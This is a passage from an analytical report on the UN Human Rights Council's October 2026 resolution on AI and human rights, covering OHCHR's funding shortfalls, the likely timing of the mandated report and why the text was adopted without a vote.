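No cost estimate for the AI draft has come to light, though delegations may have seen one online. In July 2026 the President told members that all the estimates received for that day's drafts were on the Council's extranet, according to the United Nations transcript. A new site, the HRC portal, had replaced the extranet by the August meeting. No evidence has emerged that the core group reduced the follow-up to lower the cost.

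The main costs of a report are staff time, consultations, editing and translation, while the main costs of a discussion are meeting time and interpretation. The AI follow-up will almost certainly cost far less than an investigation such as the one on South Sudan ($5.9 million).

An estimate doesn't provide any money, though. The General Assembly approves the UN's regular budget, and member states fund it through compulsory contributions. If they pay late or not in full, the secretariat has less cash than the budget allows it to spend. OHCHR may therefore be unable to do the work on time, even if the Council adopts a resolution with a sound estimate and the Assembly approves the amount.

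### How short of money was OHCHR?

Dabo gave the August meeting these figures for OHCHR's regular budget:

- approved for 2025: $246.47 million
- approved for 2026: $221.19 million, a cut of $25.28 million
- received by late August 2026: around 80% of the 2026 amount, or roughly $177 million

The amount received was about 28% below the budget approved for 2025. Spending may have fallen by less, because OHCHR may not have received its full budget in 2025 either, and more money could still arrive before the end of 2026. Even if every state had paid in full, OHCHR would have had 10% less than the year before because its budget had been cut.

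OHCHR also receives the money in instalments, which Dabo said made long-term planning difficult. For example, if the AI report needed a specialist for nine months and OHCHR had the cash for only three, it could not safely offer a nine-month contract. Money that arrived in the seventh month would be too late for much of the research.

Limits on recruitment make this worse. Dabo said that OHCHR could not fill new field posts on economic and social rights and on development, and that its technical assistance to the Democratic Republic of the Congo lacked specialists such as forensic scientists. AI work also needs unusual skills, since a lawyer who knows the human rights treaties may not be able to judge a bias audit. OHCHR has staff who can write about AI, as its June study shows, but they may be the same people who have to organise the meeting under resolution 59/11 and report on it.

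The Council had less meeting time as well. Under the UN's savings measures in Geneva, it had to cut the number of meetings by at least 10% from 2024, and it met that target at its first two sessions of 2026. For the 63rd session, it limited speeches in general debates to 90 seconds. It also capped interactive dialogues, in which delegations question an expert or official, at 90 minutes, with 15 for the expert, 60 for states and 15 for NGOs.

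These limits formally applied only to the 63rd session, but the savings measures behind them continue "until further notice". If the June discussion is a dialogue under the same cap, and each speaker has 90 seconds, 40 states and ten NGOs will be able to speak. A panel might get more time, since several at the 63rd session had two hours.

### Pressure to merge and space out resolutions

Dabo praised states for their efforts to "streamline, downsize, merge, or conclude mandates" and called such steps critical. Australia offered one at the same meeting, saying that future versions of its resolution with Timor-Leste on national human rights institutions, the official bodies that monitor rights inside a country, would come every three years. Moving a resolution from a two-year to a three-year cycle means two negotiations in six years instead of three, and gives OHCHR more time to finish one set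 of tasks before the next arrives.

Egypt was spacing out another resolution while helping to launch the AI text. It belonged to the group behind the resolution on local government, which the Council had last adopted in October 2024. South Korea said the group would wait until September 2027 to renew it. A delegation can make room for a new subject by returning to an old one less often, but the UN saves less if new texts fill the gaps.

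Pressure to cut costs had been building all year. According to UN Geneva (2026), several resolutions that the Council adopted at its 61st session, early in the year, referred to cost-saving measures. Yet the Universal Rights Group counted 28 texts at the session of June and July 2026, up from 26 a year earlier. States seem to find it easier to trim their resolutions than to give them up. The number of resolutions is a poor measure of their cost, however, since a text that requires no new work costs little to carry out, while an investigation can cost millions.

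Some delegations worried that savings would go too far. China regretted that OHCHR had not carried out some of the work the Council had ordered. Uruguay said the UN had for years been asking its human rights system to do more with less, and warned against reforms that reduced its real capacity. It was particularly concerned about states with few resources, which depend more on the UN's advice.

Uruguay's concern also applies to the AI resolution, which promises developing countries help with skills and technology. The cash shortage was already hurting OHCHR's technical assistance. A report recommending that a small country audit its AI systems will do little good there if nobody can help it learn how.

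### Will the report arrive on time?

OHCHR's recent record is better than its finances might suggest. The table shows four reports that it had to prepare under similar conditions:

| Subject | Requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technologies, with a focus on AI | July 2025 | Published on 18 June 2026, during the session at which it was due |
| Access to medicines and vaccines | Mid-2025 | Postponed to the 63rd session and expected there |
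| Lawsuits used to silence critics | July 2024 | At risk, then expected on schedule for the 63rd session |
| Human rights and local government | October 2024 | At risk, then expected on schedule for the 63rd session |

The closest precedent is the report on digital technologies, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre dates to 18 June. It covers nearly the same subject, and OHCHR produced it in a little over 11 months, about as long as it will have for the new report. OHCHR can also reuse much of the research from that report. But it had a similar amount of time for the report on medicines and had to postpone it, so the new report could be delayed too. OHCHR had just over two years for the report on lawsuits and just under two for the one on local government.

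So the AI report will probably reach the Council in the autumn of 2027, though there is a real chance it will slip to early 2028. It is less likely to arrive early enough for delegations to study it properly. The June study came out three days after the session opened, and CADE notes that it was an advance unedited version, which OHCHR releases before final editing and usually before translation. Dabo expected several reports for the 63rd session to be late and unedited too. Two weeks before that session opened, 36 of its 86 reports were online in all the UN's official languages.

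A late report in English inconveniences a large mission with its own lawyers, but a three-person mission that works in French may have to go into the debate without having read it.

Cheap consultations could do more damage. To finish the reports on lawsuits and local government, OHCHR held smaller meetings online, often in a single language, and Dabo acknowledged that this made it harder to hear from a wide range of people. The same approach would be awkward for a report under this resolution, in which the Council worries about languages that AI systems handle badly and wants developing countries to participate fully in the discussion. A farmers' group whose members speak only Quechua could tell OHCHR a lot about such systems, but its members couldn't take part in an English-only video call. Written submissions in several languages would help, if OHCHR could pay to translate them.

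Two months after the adoption, there is no known concept note, call for submissions or other step to carry out the two requests. This is not yet a sign of delay for the discussion, because in August 2026, two weeks before the 63rd session opened, some concept notes for its panels had not yet appeared. The report needs an earlier start, and OHCHR would probably have to ask for submissions by spring 2027 to make proper use of them.

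## What did states say at the adoption, and why was there no vote?

No transcript, summary record or press release from the Council's meeting of 6 October 2026 has been found, so it is not known how the sponsors introduced the draft, who commented on it, or whether any state explained its position or dissociated itself. No member asked for a vote, and none has said publicly why, but votes on comparable texts suggest three reasons. The resolution asked little of governments, several of its most likely opponents had no seat on the Council, and a member could record an objection without forcing a vote.

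### What governments put in writing

Bangladesh is the only state outside the Council whose written statement on the adoption has been found. Its mission's press release, which bdnews24.com reported the same evening, Geneva time, confirms that the core group presented the draft during the session. The site described the result as *sarbasammatikrame*, a Bangla word that can mean "by consensus" or "unanimously" and literally refers to everyone's agreement. The word doesn't rule out criticism of the draft by some members, because it would be a normal way to report any adoption without a vote. A lead sponsor's announcement is also unlikely to list other governments' reservations.

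Switzerland, which had a seat on the Council, took no position on Bangladesh's text in the 7 October statement that Ziegler reproduces. It did mention two resolutions on transitional justice that a Swiss-led coalition had brought.

Any transcript of the meeting that appears will need to be read with care, because the UN makes its online transcripts with speech recognition software and warns that they are not official records. In the transcript of a debate early in the 63rd session (UN, 2026), a speaker complains of "the vesting impacts", evidently an error for "devastating". The UN notes on the same page that it has since cut the recording from 3 hours 22 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes, so parts of the text may no longer match the audio.

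Most such errors are harmless, but a dissociation can depend on one word. If the software missed the "not" in "we do not join the consensus on paragraph 12", it would reverse a government's position. The official summary record is safer for checking a government's position, although it condenses the speeches.

### Concerns that states had raised elsewhere

Governments had spoken about several relevant subjects before the adoption. Their remarks indicate where objections might have come from, but they don't show what anyone said on 6 October.

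Bangladesh and Egypt had put development and access at the centre of their August speeches, and these were probably a safe choice. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean hold 34 of the Council's 47 seats. A few of those 34 members, such as Japan and South Korea, are not developing countries, but most of the 34 stood to gain from promises of cooperation and technology.

The most likely reservation would have come from richer states and concerned technology transfer. They often want UN texts to specify that transfers should be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. It is not known whether the AI resolution contains that phrase. If it doesn't, a government could have accepted the paragraph on technology transfer and explained that it interpreted the paragraph that way.

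**Sovereignty and national law.** Venezuela and Eritrea, which had abstained on the Council's 2021 resolution on digital technologies, returned to this theme in the September debate without mentioning AI, according to the UN transcript. Venezuela wanted the UN to provide technical cooperation only with a state's consent and without interfering in its domestic affairs. Eritrea criticised the Council for favouring some rights over others and said that states "cannot be placed on a trajectory defined by Western countries".

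Governments with these views had fairly little to oppose in the AI resolution. It addresses all states without singling any out, and it says that rules on AI should take account of national contexts. These governments would also have found it hard to present a text led by Bangladesh as a Western project, even with Austria and Greece in the core group.

**Duplication and cost.** South Korea and the European Union had called in August for better use of the UN's resources. South Korea and nine EU countries had seats on the Council, so any of them could have called for a vote.

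But neither had openly criticised the AI draft, which added only a discussion and a report to the Council's workload. A cost estimate does not by itself lead to a vote either, as the leprosy draft showed in July.

Governments that wanted to protect their technology industries had little new to oppose, because the resolution creates no binding duties for companies. The United States, which might have had the most to protect, was not taking part in the Council.

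Disputes over particular rights terms can prevent consensus even when most of a text is uncontroversial. Professor Yuval Shany's summary of the resolution for the Institute for Ethics in AI mentions profiling and violence but not sexual orientation or gender identity, which regularly divide the Council.

### Brazil's two drafts in July 2025

The closest precedent is resolution 59/11, which the Council adopted without a vote in July 2025. No speech, explanation of position or dissociation on it has been found, so any objections to it can't be compared with those of 2026. But another draft at the same session helps to show how a text's subject can affect its chances.

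Brazil was a main sponsor of both drafts. The second concerned the independent expert on violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. According to a UN Human Rights Council summary record, Brazil told members that the expert dealt with a specific and serious problem, pointed to 17 thematic reports and many country visits by those who had held the post, and said the sponsors hoped for consensus. The Council instead adopted the draft by a vote of 29 to 15, with 3 abstentions.

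So a sponsor's wish for consensus, which Bangladesh also expressed, does little to prevent a vote if some members reject the subject itself. New technologies had not divided the Council in that way. Even when the Council voted on its digital technologies resolution in 2021, no member voted against it.

The list of states behind 59/11 is also useful. The catalogue entry by the UN Human Rights Council names 40 sponsors before the adoption, and 14 of them were members of the Council in October 2026:

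- Albania, Bulgaria, Estonia, North Macedonia and Slovenia
- France, Iceland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom
- Brazil and Ecuador
- Cyprus and South Korea

These governments had sponsored South Korea's broader text on the same subject only 15 months earlier. They could still have disliked Bangladesh's text, particularly if they thought one series of resolutions was enough. But any of them that called a vote would have had to explain why it objected to this text after sponsoring the earlier one.

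The states known to have held back from earlier texts are a smaller group, and not all of them could vote in October 2026:

| Text | Known resistance | Council seat in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council resolution 47/23 (2021) | China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstained | China only |
| Council resolution 53/29 (2023) | China and India dissociated themselves | Both |
| Council resolution 59/11 (2025) | None found | Not applicable |
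| General Assembly resolution 80/215 | 3 votes against and 4 abstentions | Names not found |

### The vote at the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/215, apparently its latest text on human rights and digital technologies, by 174 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. No roll call or explanation of vote has been found, so it is not known which three states voted against it or why.

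The totals still limit how much opposition there could have been among the Council's members. Of the Assembly's 193 members, 181 voted or abstained and 12 did neither. Even in the very unlikely case that those 12 and the seven states that opposed the resolution or abstained were all members of the Council in 2026, 28 of the Council's 47 members, more than half, would have voted for 80/215.

This is better evidence of the likely result of a vote in Geneva than of whether there would be one. Any single member can force a vote, and the Assembly has about four times as many members as the Council. The United States could call a vote in the Assembly, but it is not a member of the Council, so it could not have called one on Bangladesh's draft, whatever it thought of the text. Without the roll call, we cannot assume that the United States was among the three states that opposed 80/215.

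The two texts also differ in scope, since 80/215 covers digital technologies in general. A state could object to a paragraph on online speech, for example, without objecting to a resolution on AI. The Assembly's vote is therefore reasonable evidence that a majority of the Council would have supported a moderate text, but much weaker evidence of any one member's view of the text the Council adopted.

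### What would a vote have achieved?

Opponents would have needed 24 votes to defeat the AI resolution if all 47 members had voted yes or no. Nothing in the record of earlier texts suggests that they could have come close to that number.

Members sometimes ask for a vote even when they are certain to lose, though. On 31 March 2026, the Council adopted a resolution on Israeli settlements by a vote of 34 to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to *U.N. Human Rights Council Resolution, "Israeli settlements in the Occupied Palestinian Territory"* (2026), a page by the advocacy group Human Rights Voices. On 7 July, the United Kingdom forced a vote on Cuba's draft on international solidarity. The result was 29 to 16, with one abstention, after Japan, Mexico and Estonia had also explained their votes, according to the UN's speaker list (2026).

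Calling a vote can be worthwhile even for a state that expects to lose, because it puts every member's choice on record and lets opponents argue later that the wording never had general support. These benefits matter most to a government that rejects the whole idea behind a text, as the United Kingdom did with international solidarity. The basic idea of the AI resolution, that existing human rights law applies to AI, was much harder to reject because the Council and the General Assembly had both accepted it in earlier texts without a vote.

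A government that objects only to certain passages has cheaper options, as the Council's treatment of a draft on child, early and forced marriage showed on the same day in July. Sudan, an observer, introduced four amendments. Switzerland, one of the draft's sponsors, asked for a vote on each, and the Council rejected them all:

| Amendment | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L.41 | 8 | 27 | 10 |
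| L.42 | 9 | 25 | 11 |
| L.43 | 9 | 23 | 13 |
| L.44 | 7 | 26 | 12 |

Pakistan, Egypt, Iraq, India and Gambia explained their positions, and the Council adopted the text without a vote. The UN list does not include what these states said. Up to nine members had wanted to change the draft, but none of them then insisted that the whole text be put to a vote.

Members can also accept a text without much enthusiasm after a long discussion. Fourteen delegations spoke after Japan introduced a draft on women and girls in humanitarian situations that day, while only three commented on a draft about civilian firearms after Ecuador introduced it. Both passed without a vote, so the adoption of the AI resolution without a vote does not show how long or how critical the discussion was.

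### China and India

Among the members that could have called a vote on the AI resolution, China and India had the clearest history of reservations about such texts. But neither is known to have opposed the Council's digital technologies resolution in 2025, and in 2023 both dissociated themselves from the consensus on a text but let it pass. In 2026, therefore, either seemed more likely to dissociate itself again than to call a vote.

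The new resolution may have been easier for them to accept than the 2023 text because developing countries led it and it gave more space to access and cooperation. But it is not known what either government asked for in the consultations, or whether its requests were met.

The resolution also left out, or worded weakly, several points that might have provoked a vote. The published accounts mention no list of prohibited uses that would have required governments to defend their own surveillance programmes one by one. In the ISHR statement, NGOs criticised gaps on surveillance and freedom of assembly. Those gaps probably made it easier for governments to let the text pass, whether or not anyone had negotiated them.
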